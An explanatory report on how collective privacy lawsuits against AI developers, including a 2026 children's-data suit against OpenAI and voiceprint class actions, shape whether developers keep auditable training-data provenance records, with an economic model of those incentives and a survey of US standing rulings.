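# How collective lawsuits over personal data affect AI developers' records of training data

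## What collective redress and data provenance are

Collective redress is any legal procedure in which one case seeks money or a court order for many people with similar claims. Lawyers use it mostly where each person has lost too little to sue alone, as with excessive fees or leaked customer records. Recently, people have also used it against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn from very large collections of text, images, sound and video, much of it personal. Such a case tends to depend on whose data is in the collection, how it got there and whether anyone agreed. Training data provenance is the record of these facts. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the threat of collective cases leads developers to keep such records in a form that outsiders can check, or mainly to write documents that protect the company.

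### A complaint from October 2026

On 13 October 2026 a mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. According to *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026), the daughter began by asking ChatGPT about dinner and homework. Later she shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of a user's style lead children to share such information, and that OpenAI then trains its models on it.

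OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for users under 18, but the plaintiffs allege that a child needs only to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), which draws on the complaint itself, they argue that this click has no legal effect under two California statutes. Under one, a child's own statement that a parent has agreed does not count as consent. The other bars minors from making contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession. If the terms are void, so is the arbitration clause in them. Such clauses usually require each customer to go to a private arbitrator alone, which would prevent a group case.

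The proposed group includes everyone in the United States who, from November 2022 on, clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then gave ChatGPT at least one token (a word fragment used to measure text for language models). The plaintiffs want a declaration that the terms are void, restitution or OpenAI's profits from the data, punitive damages, and a share of OpenAI's equity or its value in cash, in proportion to the tokens each child supplied. They compare OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and owes the value of the wine. No court has ruled on these claims. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the day after this one was filed. In response to those suits, OpenAI said that it disagreed with the allegations and pointed to the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which it released in August.

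Payment by the token would require fairly detailed records of how many tokens came from each child's account and, if payment is to follow the value of the models, which models were trained on them. The definition of the group also raises a difficulty, because it covers every child regardless of the age the child typed, and that may well be the only age OpenAI has on file.

This was the only class action among the thirteen complaints against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) list for 13 and 14 October in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, but other developers had faced several earlier in the year. In the second week of May, Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions against Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists,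 voice actors*). They allege that the companies took voiceprints (mathematical representations of a person's voice) from their recordings to train speech models. Independent musicians had already brought similar claims against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). In March two people sued Meta over its camera-equipped smart glasses. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, traces that suit to a Swedish newspaper investigation, which found that contractors in Kenya label wearers' footage, including footage of people undressing, to train Meta's AI. The plaintiffs have since added claims for bystanders (Law360, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). In another proposed class action, two users allege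 that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In September Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, had reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Some privacy suits against AI companies don't concern training. One described by PPC Land (2026), also from May, is about advertising trackers that allegedly passed ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google.

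### Who is in the case, and who pays for it

An opt-out class action binds everyone in a defined group except those who ask to leave it. American claims for money usually take this form. The plaintiffs file for a "proposed" class, which a judge must then certify. Certification involves finding that the members' claims share enough common questions to be tried together. The named plaintiffs also need standing, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury. In the smart-glasses suit, the original proposed class was everyone who had bought any of eight models in the United States. *‘Seeing Everything’*, on the consumer site ClassAction.org, explains that buyers don't need to do anything to be included and typically get a notice with their options if the case settles. Much of the threat to a company comes from including people who take no action, because even a modest sum per person can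 add up to a very large total.

An opt-in action covers only the people who sign up to it. Most people do not sign up when the sum at stake is small, so these groups tend to be far smaller than those in opt-out actions.

In a representative action, an association or other representative brings the case on behalf of a group. In consumer cases, EU law gives this role to qualified entities, which are non-profit bodies approved by member states. Dutch law generally uses an opt-out system that binds Dutch residents unless they leave the group, while German law uses an opt-in system that requires consumers to register.

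American class action lawyers are normally paid only if they win or settle, in which case the judge approves a fee, often a quarter to a third of the fund. The loser does not ordinarily pay the winner's lawyers, though some statutes make an exception. In most of Europe the loser does pay, so an association that sues needs reserves or a commercial funder, who takes a share of the proceeds. EU rules require member states to guard against funders' conflicts of interest, protect individual consumers from the costs in nearly all cases, and allow no more than a modest sign-up fee. All else equal, a lawyer paid a share of the money has less reason to hold out for a promise about record-keeping than an association founded to defend privacy does.

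### The laws that plaintiffs use

- Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of it a right to compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress or loss of control over data.
- Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue in the person's name and, where national law allows it, to collect the compensation.
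- The EU Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets qualified entities seek injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something) and redress for consumers when a trader breaks any of a long list of EU laws, to which the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, belongs from August 2026.
- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires written notice and a written release before a company collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, and lets people sue for a fixed sum without proof of loss.
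- US wiretap laws, chiefly the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and the stricter California Invasion of Privacy Act, forbid the interception of communications without consent.
- US privacy torts, civil wrongs that judges developed case by case, cover highly offensive intrusions into a person's private affairs.

The children's complaint instead combines the law on minors' contracts with a claim of unjust enrichment, the idea that a company must give back what it gained unfairly. The wiretap claims are unsettled. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed early cases over generative AI and found rulings for both sides. In one of these cases, a federal judge in California refused in November 2025 to dismiss a class action against Invoca, whose software records consumers' calls to its client companies.

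### What a provenance record contains

The record below is an invented example of data provenance. It describes a set of podcast recordings that a developer collected to train speech models, and the last column gives one way an outsider with access could test each entry.

| Field | Entry | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 212,000 episodes, which a crawler (a program that copies web content automatically) took from 9,400 public feeds; a log gives each file's address and hash (a short digital fingerprint of the file) | Recompute the hashes from the stored files |
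| Date | 3 to 19 March 2025 | Look for episodes that came out after 19 March |
| Terms | A copy of each feed's terms on the day of copying; 1,150 forbid automated copying | Compare with a public web archive |
| Consent | Signed releases from the hosts of 600 feeds; none from other hosts or from any guest | Contact a sample of the hosts |
| Later filtering | On 2 April 2025 a script removed 18,000 episodes with children's voices; a list of them survives | Rerun the script |
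| Models trained on it | Model A (June 2025); model B, built from A (January 2026) | Search the settings files of both training runs for the dataset's name |
| Deletion requests | 26 speakers asked; staff deleted their 340 episodes; models A and B unchanged | Search storage and backups for the 340 hashes |

Such a record is auditable, meaning an outsider can use it to check the developer's claims against the data. If the developer truthfully announced only that it trains on publicly available recordings, nobody could test the statement or learn from it whether a particular narrator's voice is in the set.

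Terms and consent have separate rows because one can exist without the other. A podcast host, for example, may license a recording without any guest having agreed to a voiceprint. The timing of notice and consent also matters. Under BIPA, a company must state the purpose and duration, and obtain a release, before it takes a voiceprint. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies at collection, before the data goes to anyone else (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A developer that wants to prove compliance therefore needs the exact notice users saw when their data was collected, not the current privacy policy.

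Non-specialists most often confuse the last two rows. Deleting data means removing files from storage and backups. A trained model is a separate, large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted slightly in response to each example. Deleting the 340 episodes does not change the weights of models A and B, so any influence the recordings had on them remains. To be certain of removing it, the developer has to destroy the models or retrain them without the episodes, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the weights to weaken the influence of chosen examples, but it is hard to show that no influence remains. Regulators have occasionally required developers to delete models. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission obliged Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition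 models it had developed with users' pictures. The remedies that Bot Mutiny lists for the children's case do not include deleting or retraining anything. The grapes-and-wine argument is instead for a share of the value that stays in the models.

### Two views of what the lawsuits do

Some lawyers expect the suits to improve the records. BLB&G (2026), a firm that represents plaintiffs, highlights an article in which its associate Sarah Schmidt says the voice cases could make companies more accountable for how they train AI, but that people outside Illinois need broader legislation. A developer facing a class of millions has to show who agreed to what, and it needs a record to do that. If the record also identifies the Illinois speakers or the accounts of minors, the developer can remove the disputed data and shrink the claim.

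There is some precedent for companies changing their practices under BIPA. The law has produced thousands of suits, most of them over time clocks that scan workers' fingerprints, and Meisel notes that companies adopted policies to comply with it and that plaintiffs then began to run short. *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, from the voice plaintiffs' lawyers at Loevy + Loevy, points out that Google already requires written consent from people who upload their voices to its Custom Voice product. Both firms have a financial interest in such suits. Consent is also easier to get for a time clock, because an employer knows every worker by name and can hand over a form, whereas a crawler collects recordings without identifying the speakers.

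Sceptics expect collective lawsuits to produce defensive paperwork, meaning documents that reduce legal exposure without changing how a company collects, uses or deletes data. They can point to OpenAI, which asked a judge in August 2026 to throw out a privacy suit, arguing that the user had agreed to its terms and privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer Gioino interviewed about the smart glasses, called Meta's liability unclear, partly because its terms already state that review of users' interactions with its AI can be "automated or manual". Broader terms strengthen this defence, and a company can write them at little cost without changing any dataset.

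Apple argues that the voice plaintiffs show only that their recordings are online and offer no facts to suggest that Apple trained on them, in a response quoted in The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). That may be true, but the argument works best while nobody outside the company can see the training set. A detailed record might defeat it, since each side must hand over relevant documents in discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a lawsuit. Still, a court filing shows what a company finds useful to argue, and its internal files could be better or worse than the filing suggests.

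Both views predict more documents after a wave of suits, so counting new policies would not help decide between them. Changes in the rows of the record would be better evidence. Suppose the developer in the example lost a voice case. If signed releases then appeared in the consent row, or the crawler began to skip feeds that forbid copying, that would support the first view. If the only new text were a broader clause in the terms of the developer's own app, that would support the second view.

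European regulators and copyright suits also push developers to document their data, so it matters when a change happens and which companies make it. A change that came soon after a privacy ruling, at companies that plaintiffs had sued but not at similar companies they hadn't, would be hard to attribute to anything else. The sceptics' case would be strongest if a developer began to erase its crawl logs sooner, or stopped recording which models used which data, once the first complaints arrived.

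## Why the threat of a lawsuit can encourage records or discourage them

Suppose a developer has trained a speech model on recordings of a million people, and each of them could claim $100. Hardly any would sue alone, because a lawyer would charge more than $100. Economists call this rational apathy, because each person sensibly ignores the loss, even though the losses total $100 million. If one person in a thousand sued anyway and won, the developer would pay $100,000.

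Van den Bergh and Visscher, in *The Preventive Function of Collective Actions for Damages in Consumer Law*, give two more reasons why victims do not sue. Many do not know that a company has broken the law, and those who know would rather let someone else sue first, since one ruling on the common facts makes every later claim cheaper. With training data, ignorance is probably the bigger obstacle, because a podcast guest gets no notice when a crawler copies an episode. A post on the blog Transformative Private Law extends the argument to the GDPR, where individual claimants also struggle to prove what caused their harm.

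Pooling the claims helps with all three problems. One investigation serves everyone, and an association that sues repeatedly gets better at spotting violations. Van den Bergh and Visscher cite surveys in which 67% of EU citizens in 2004, and 77% in 2006, said they would be more willing to go to court if they could join others. Saying so didn't commit them to joining, and the rules for joining probably matter more. On average, at most 0.6% of members opt out of American class actions, so an opt-out case would keep nearly all of the $100 million at stake, while an opt-in action that 2% of the people joined would put $2 million at stake.

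*Why Enable Litigation?* argues that small-claims class actions are valuable mainly because their decrees, settlements and threats affect everyone else, and that compensation is relatively unimportant. The Transformative Private Law post treats deterrence as a by-product of full compensation. A settlement that obliges a developer to log its sources but pays people nothing could be a good one on the first view, but on the second it would leave the injury unrepaired.

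The threat of damages is less certain to change behaviour than the theory suggests. *Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter* cites a 2012 experiment by Cardi and colleagues, in which people were just as willing to take risks when threatened with liability. Companies probably respond more than individuals do, because they have lawyers to work out their exposure. But a company that works out its exposure may decide not to keep records.

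### Records prove consent, and they also prove use

A signed release from a podcast host helps the developer by showing that the host agreed, while a log of file addresses and hashes helps the claimants by showing that the developer copied the episode.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, studied a similar problem in corporate crime. They distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without changing the chance that the firm gets caught, from policing measures such as monitoring and reporting, which raise that chance. Under strict liability, a firm pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it was. This encourages preventive measures but has what they call "perverse effects" on policing measures. A securities firm that tapes its brokers' calls will deter some lies to customers, but the tapes are also evidence of the lies they fail to deter.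 If the extra liability exceeds what the firm saves by deterring lies, it is better off not taping.

In Arlen and Kraakman's terms, getting consent is a preventive measure and logging sources is largely a policing measure. Their analysis fits imperfectly because it concerns employees who break the law against the firm's interests, whereas a developer's crawling is company policy. It also sets aside some special problems of private suits. Still, the incentive they describe depends only on the firm's chance of having to pay, and a log of sources raises that chance.

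The effect is large only if claimants have trouble proving on their own that their data was used. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds that they often do. Claimants have to justify their requests for evidence, and often need that same evidence to do so. Companies also resist these requests by citing trade secrets, users' privacy and the burden of searching enormous datasets. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, though the rate for forensic software may not apply to training data. When courts did compel disclosure in the paper's cases, clear flaws in the systems often led to settlements. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal opinions about AI, finds that standing and arbitration often ended claims before anyone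 could litigate the harm.

### A model of the developer's choice

The model needs seven quantities:

- q is the chance that someone brings a collective case.
- N is the number of people whose data is in the training set.
- d is the damages for each person.
- c is the share of those people whose valid consent the records would prove.
- C is the cost of keeping the records.
- p₁ is the chance that claimants prove use if the developer has records.
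- p₀ is the chance that they prove it if the developer has none.

A developer without records cannot prove anyone's consent, so if it loses it pays all N people. A developer with records pays only the people who did not consent, but is more likely to lose. Records are the cheaper choice when

q × p₁ × (1 − c) × N × d + C < q × p₀ × N × d

Suppose a developer used recordings of one million people, each with a potential claim of $100, and has a 50% chance of being sued. Suppose also that keeping records costs $2 million, and that a suit succeeds with probability p₁ = 0.8 if the developer has records and p₀ = 0.1 if it doesn't. Without records, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million. With records and 70% consent, the remaining 300,000 people have claims worth $30 million. The expected payment is then 0.5 × 0.8 × $30 million, or $12 million, and the records bring the total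 to $14 million. The developer therefore expects to save $9 million by not knowing, or at least not writing down, whose recordings it used.

Rearranging the inequality gives the share of consent at which records start to pay:

c > 1 − p₀/p₁ + C / (q × p₁ × N × d)

With these figures the threshold is 1 − 0.125 + 0.05, or 92.5%. The size of the threat (q, N and d) affects only the last term, 0.05, so even a tenfold rise in damages, to $1,000 a person, would lower the threshold only to 88%. Higher damages make both choices more expensive but do little to change which is cheaper. The ratio of p₀ to p₁ matters far more. If claimants had a 40% chance of proving use without the developer's records, the threshold would be 55%. With 70% consent, keeping records would be the cheaper choice once that chance passed 28%.

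The choice also affects the developer's incentive to ask for consent. With full records, each additional valid consent saves the developer 0.5 × 0.8 × $100, or $40. Without records, an additional consent saves nothing, because the developer could not prove it in court.

Another, cheaper option is to keep the signed releases but never log what the crawler copied. Suppose the releases alone cost $1 million to keep. Claimants still have only a 10% chance of proving use, and even if they prove it, 70% of them have no claim. The expected cost is then $1.5 million plus $1 million for the releases, or $2.5 million, half the cost of keeping no records. This is close to what sceptics mean by defensive paperwork. Every document in the file may be genuine, but an outsider could not use them to find out what is in the training set.

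### When courts presume use

The obvious remedy is to make missing records count against the developer. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) gives a theory for doing so. It begins with a version of a 1948 American case in which two hunters carelessly fired identical ammunition and one shot hit the plaintiff, who could not tell whose it was. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Porat and Stein call the plaintiff's difficulty "evidential damage". They argue that anyone who negligently makes the facts harder to establish should either pay for the resulting drop in the claim's settlement value or lose the case when the evidence leaves the question open.

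If a developer instead had to disprove use, and that presumption raised p₀ to 0.8, having no records would cost 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $40 million. Full records would still cost $14 million.

| What the developer keeps | Claimants rarely prove use without a log (p₀ = 0.1) | Courts presume use without a log (p₀ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5m | $40m |
| Signed releases only | $2.5m | $13m |
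| Releases and a log of sources | $14m | $14m |

The presumption gives the developer a strong reason to keep its releases, but alone it does not increase the value of the log, which costs another $1 million. The log becomes more valuable once people whose recordings are *not* in the set can also claim. Suppose there are another million of them, and the developer cannot show that it never copied their recordings. If it keeps only the releases, it expects to pay for 1.3 million people, at a total cost of $53 million including the files. If it also keeps a log, it can exclude the second million, and its cost stays at $14 million.

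The presumption also gives a developer with almost no consent little reason to keep records. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, keeping full records costs less than keeping none only if consent exceeds 5%. In the podcast example in the previous section, 600 of 9,400 feeds, a little over 6%, came with signed releases. A company that had scraped everything without asking would expect to pay $42 million with records and $40 million without, unless it also needed the log to exclude outsiders.

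Existing law only partly supports Porat and Stein. Courts have long presumed the worst against a party that destroys evidence. In 1722 an English court told a jury to assume the highest value for a jewel that a goldsmith had taken from the plaintiff's ring. But Porat and Stein describe the modern presumption as usually discretionary, and the law as unsettled on whether careless destruction is enough to trigger it. Some English courts have used it only to set the amount of damages, in one case where a copyright infringer's invoices and stock records were missing. For training data, a presumption limited to damages would raise d for developers without records and leave p₀ unchanged. In the example, damages against them would have to reach $280 a person before full records became cheaper than none at 70% consent.

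Medical records are a closer parallel. The Alaska Supreme Court held in 1994 that a hospital that negligently breached its duty to keep a patient's records might have to disprove malpractice. But a developer that never logged its training data has destroyed nothing, and a claimant would first need to show that some law entitled her to the information. Porat and Stein argue that failing to create evidence can be treated like destroying it if there was a duty to create it and its absence deprives the claimant of an argument she could otherwise have made. They also hold that nobody should have to spend more to avoid the uncertainty than the uncertainty would cost.

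Arlen and Kraakman favour a different solution, in which the law sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that carry out duties such as monitoring and reporting. Even a firm that carries out all of them still pays something, so it has a reason to prevent the wrong. In the example, a court could leave damages at $100 a person for developers without records and reduce them for developers that kept a full log. At 70% consent, damages would have to fall below $25 a person for the log to save the developer money. People who never agreed would then have a record showing that their data was in the set, but would get less than a quarter of their damages. Raising the penalty for missing records would avoid that reduction.

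Another way to encourage records is to shield them from opponents. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had made companies' environmental audits privileged to encourage firms to look for their own violations. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that such privileges do not give firms proper incentives to monitor and report. A similar privilege for training data records would also prevent outsiders from checking even an excellent log.

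### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula treats the chance of a suit as fixed, but lawyers choose their targets. A lawyer who gets 30% of any recovery expects 0.3 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $3 million, from suing the developer without records, and 0.3 × 0.8 × $30 million, or $7.2 million, from suing the one with full records. If either case costs $4 million to run, she sues only the developer with full records. She can choose this way only if she knows about the records before she files, so the threat of a suit is mainly a reason not to publish them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies usually limit what they share about their training data. Fear of competitors would have the same effect, so this secrecy alone doesn't show that lawsuits are the reason.

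Weak claims give developers a reason to keep records. Van den Bergh and Visscher warn that a lawyer may bring an unfounded case because a large company would rather settle than pay for long litigation. A developer with consent from nearly everyone whose data it used can end such a case early if it can readily produce the releases.

Settlement also depends on how closely the two sides agree about what the case is worth. Without a log, the claimants might put their chance of proving use at 30% and the developer might put it at 10%. If $100 million is at stake, the claimants expect to win $30 million and the developer expects to lose $10 million. If a trial would cost each side $5 million, the claimants will accept no less than $25 million and the developer will pay no more than $15 million, so they don't settle. With a log, both can count the same 300,000 people. If the claimants think they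 have an 85% chance of winning $30 million and the developer thinks they have a 75% chance, both would prefer any settlement between $20.5 million and $27.5 million to a trial. Records therefore make a settlement easier to reach and probably larger.

An expected cost also doesn't show the spread of outcomes. In the example, the developer with full records has a 40% chance of paying $30 million, and the developer without them has a 5% chance of paying $100 million. A large company may prefer to go without full records, which is cheaper on average. A start-up that a $100 million payment would bankrupt might pay for records to avoid that outcome, or might decide against them because it cannot lose more than it has. Insurance reduces the fear of bankruptcy. If a policy covered 80% of any award, the expected cost would be $1 million for the developer without full records and $4.4 million for the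 one with them, which would still pay for all of its record-keeping. An insurer that asked to see the records before quoting a price could make keeping full records the cheaper choice.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during AI training, a developer can be liable for acquiring and copying data, and adjusting a model's outputs afterwards generally cannot undo that liability. Besides damages, the remedies can include algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model built on unlawfully obtained data. A model may be worth far more than the damages owed to the people in its training set, so even a small chance of such an order could outweigh everything else in the formula. A record of which models used which data makes the order easier to obtain, but it also lets the developer show that its other models did not use the unlawfully obtained data. It is therefore hard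 to say in general whether the risk of deletion encourages or discourages records.

Concern for reputation can also encourage or discourage records. A large suit can damage a company's name whether or not the claimants win, so a company may keep fewer records if it expects that to make a suit less likely. But a company that sells to hospitals or banks may lose customers if it cannot say where its data came from.

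Developers have other uses for records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the data a model learns from strongly affects its behaviour, so information about the data can help manage risks. A developer may also want the log to find corrupted files, renew licences or answer a regulator. In the example, with 70% consent and p₀ at 0.1, full records would be the better choice only if these benefits were worth more than $9 million. The log would also be evidence in other disputes, including copyright and breach-of-contract claims over the same recordings.

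### Compliance on paper

The formula assumes that judges can tell valid consent from a document that merely mentions it. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, gave reasons to doubt this in *Working Law* (2016), a book on American employment discrimination. In her theory, called legal endogeneity, companies largely end up deciding what the law requires of them. A law sets a broad goal, such as equal treatment at work, and doesn't say exactly what an employer must do. Personnel and compliance staff fill the gap with policies, training sessions and complaint procedures, which they design partly to reduce the company's legal risk. As other employers copy these measures, they come to look like what a responsible company does. Judges then accept them as evidence that the company obeyed the law, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

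Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and attended product demonstrations and webinars. He concludes that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" are replacing adherence to the law. Some rules, including consent requirements, are so vague that staff can read them narrowly. The clear ones are often about procedure, so software can generate the paperwork. Interviews are good evidence of how compliance staff understand their work, but weaker evidence of what would have happened to people's data without the paperwork.

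In the model, Waldman's argument is about c, the share of consent that the records prove. If a court accepted a clause in the terms of service as valid consent from 95% of users, a developer with full records would face an expected cost of $4 million, compared with $5 million for a developer with none. It would keep a detailed log even with p₀ at 0.1, but nearly every entry in the consent column would refer to the same clause, which few users had read. Only companies with users can rely on such a clause, because a developer that crawls the web has no agreement with the people whose voices it collects.

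Something like this already happens with licences for AI datasets and models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a large-scale audit, describes components labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, but missing the licence text and notices that should come with it. A developer that relies on the label can record a licence but can't show that it met the licence's conditions. The audit concerns copyright rather than personal data, and the missing documents could result from careless copying rather than fear of lawsuits.

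Other scholars accept much of this account but resist the conclusion that such structures are useless. Introducing an interview with Waldman on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove called many privacy laws and company programmes "generally a good thing", although he considers their shortcomings significant. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, holds that turning legal duties into management routines is not always harmful. Routines can matter for records because even a privacy officer hired for show may ask where a dataset came from, and somebody then has to find out. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective.

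*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

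The results may not transfer from factories to training data, because an inspector can visit a factory's chimney but a training set usually has no inspector. If they do transfer, they pose a problem for collective redress. A class action is an explicit threat, and it usually gives outsiders one look at the company's files, years after the data was collected, whereas a regulator can come back every year. Promises to keep records would then be more reliable from a developer that nobody had yet sued than from one that made them to end a case.

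## Court rulings on proving whose data was used

In the model above, whether a developer gains by keeping records depends mostly on p₀, the chance that claimants can prove use of their data without those records. Court rulings are the most direct evidence about p₀, because a judge who dismisses a case has to explain what the plaintiff was missing. They show that a plaintiff who can't find out what a company holds often loses the whole case. But they can't be used to calculate p₀, since many suits settle or end without a written opinion, and they don't show whether any developer changed its record-keeping in response.

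### What counts as an injury

US federal judges decide whether a plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury, before they consider whether the company broke the law. The current test of a concrete injury comes from the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked 8,185 people as a "potential match" to names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals, and had sent the alerts on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held that these 1,853 people had suffered a harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 could not recover damages, because a misleading note that nobody outside the company reads causes no concrete harm.

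Congress can give people a right to sue, the justices reasoned, but breaking a statute is not itself an injury. The harm must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Every class member therefore needs standing to recover damages, according to *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021), a post on Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers at Covington, a firm that defends companies. Both sides in *TransUnion* accepted the figure of 1,853, but there is rarely an agreed list of the people in a training set.

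A recording kept in a training set and never heard by outsiders seems comparable to the note in TransUnion's files. The same kind of comparison helped OpenAI in November 2024, when Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by the news publisher Raw Story over the removal of copyright details from articles used for training. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Big ruling* (2024), Raw Story lacked standing because it had not alleged that OpenAI disseminated copies of the articles without those details. The *Raw Story Order* (2024) relies on *TransUnion* for its standing test. The ruling is only a partial guide to privacy suits because the claim concerned copyright information, not personal data.

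In the Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied *TransUnion* to online tracking. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet supplies website that used Clarity, Microsoft software that records visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing so that the site's owner can replay a visit. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and argued that any breach of a privacy statute is an injury. Judge Jed Rakoff, writing for the court, disagreed: "there existed no free-roaming privacy right at common law". Judges had instead recognised four specific wrongs:

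- intruding on someone's seclusion
- appropriating someone's name or likeness
- publicising someone's private life
- placing someone in a false light

Popa had to describe a harm similar in kind to one of these. At most, Clarity had gathered her pet-store preferences and her street name. Rakoff compared this to a shop clerk noticing which aisles are busy, and contrasted it with a neighbour photographing a bedroom through a telescopic lens. He accepted that such software could be offensive if it captured sensitive medical or financial information.

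Popa relied on intrusion and publicity. People whose voices or faces were used to train a generative model might do better relying on appropriation, at least if the model can imitate them. But a company that trains on a voice without reproducing it could say it has appropriated nothing.

Federal appeals courts apply *TransUnion* differently. The Eleventh Circuit has compared a plaintiff's harm with each element of a traditional tort, while the Third Circuit asks only whether the kind of harm is similar. Dempsey's *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing* describes the Ninth Circuit as slightly more restrictive than some others. The Ninth Circuit's rulings matter a great deal for AI because it covers California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based.

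### Dismissals and survivals in 2026

Judges in California have since dismissed suits over information far more sensitive than pet supply preferences. In February a man who had searched a health website for genital warts lost his suit because, as Inside Class Actions reports, the search terms did not reveal his own medical history. In April a judge dismissed a suit against Meta over software on food bank websites that allegedly passed on visitors' addresses and their intent to seek help with food. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs had also consented and had proposed too broad a class. In June a judge rejected a suit over tracking on hotel websites because, according to Inside Class Actions, the plaintiff had explained how the technology "theoretically works" but had not shown what it did to her.

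The July ruling on Gemini, Google's AI model, had the same outcome. Two users alleged that Google had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, so that it tracked their private communications. Their complaint listed the kinds of information at risk, such as financial and medical records, but according to the National Law Review it identified no particular message. Judge Noel Wise found that they had not alleged any effect on their own data. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her examples of effects they might have noticed, including targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions. She also found that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off, as Vivian Wen explains on the Covington blog. The judge gave them 21 days to amend their complaint.

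Users can see an advertisement, but they can't see that a model was trained on their emails, because training would change the weights very slightly and leave the inbox looking the same. Plaintiffs in a training case would therefore struggle to supply the signs that Wise suggested, unless the model happened to repeat their data. Turning off a setting would not undo earlier training, which may give these plaintiffs a better claim to a court order than the Gemini users had.

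Courts elsewhere have been similarly strict about data without names attached. In May the Third Circuit rejected a case about recordings of visits to Spirit Airlines' website, ruling that collecting anonymised information is not a concrete injury (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Session Replay Code Class Action*). In New York, a judge dismissed a suit over an AI-powered marketing platform that allegedly made money from people's email addresses and device details. The plaintiffs said in August that they would ask for reconsideration (Mealey's, *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit*, 2026).

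Other suits went ahead. In January a California judge held that two web users had standing to sue the data broker OpenX under state and federal wiretap laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenX Technologies Consumer Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2026). In another California case, a company had allegedly intercepted what people watched on smart televisions. The judge found an injury because the company collected identifiable viewing histories, profiled viewers and commercialised the results, but dismissed several claims on other grounds (Law360, *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed*, 2026).

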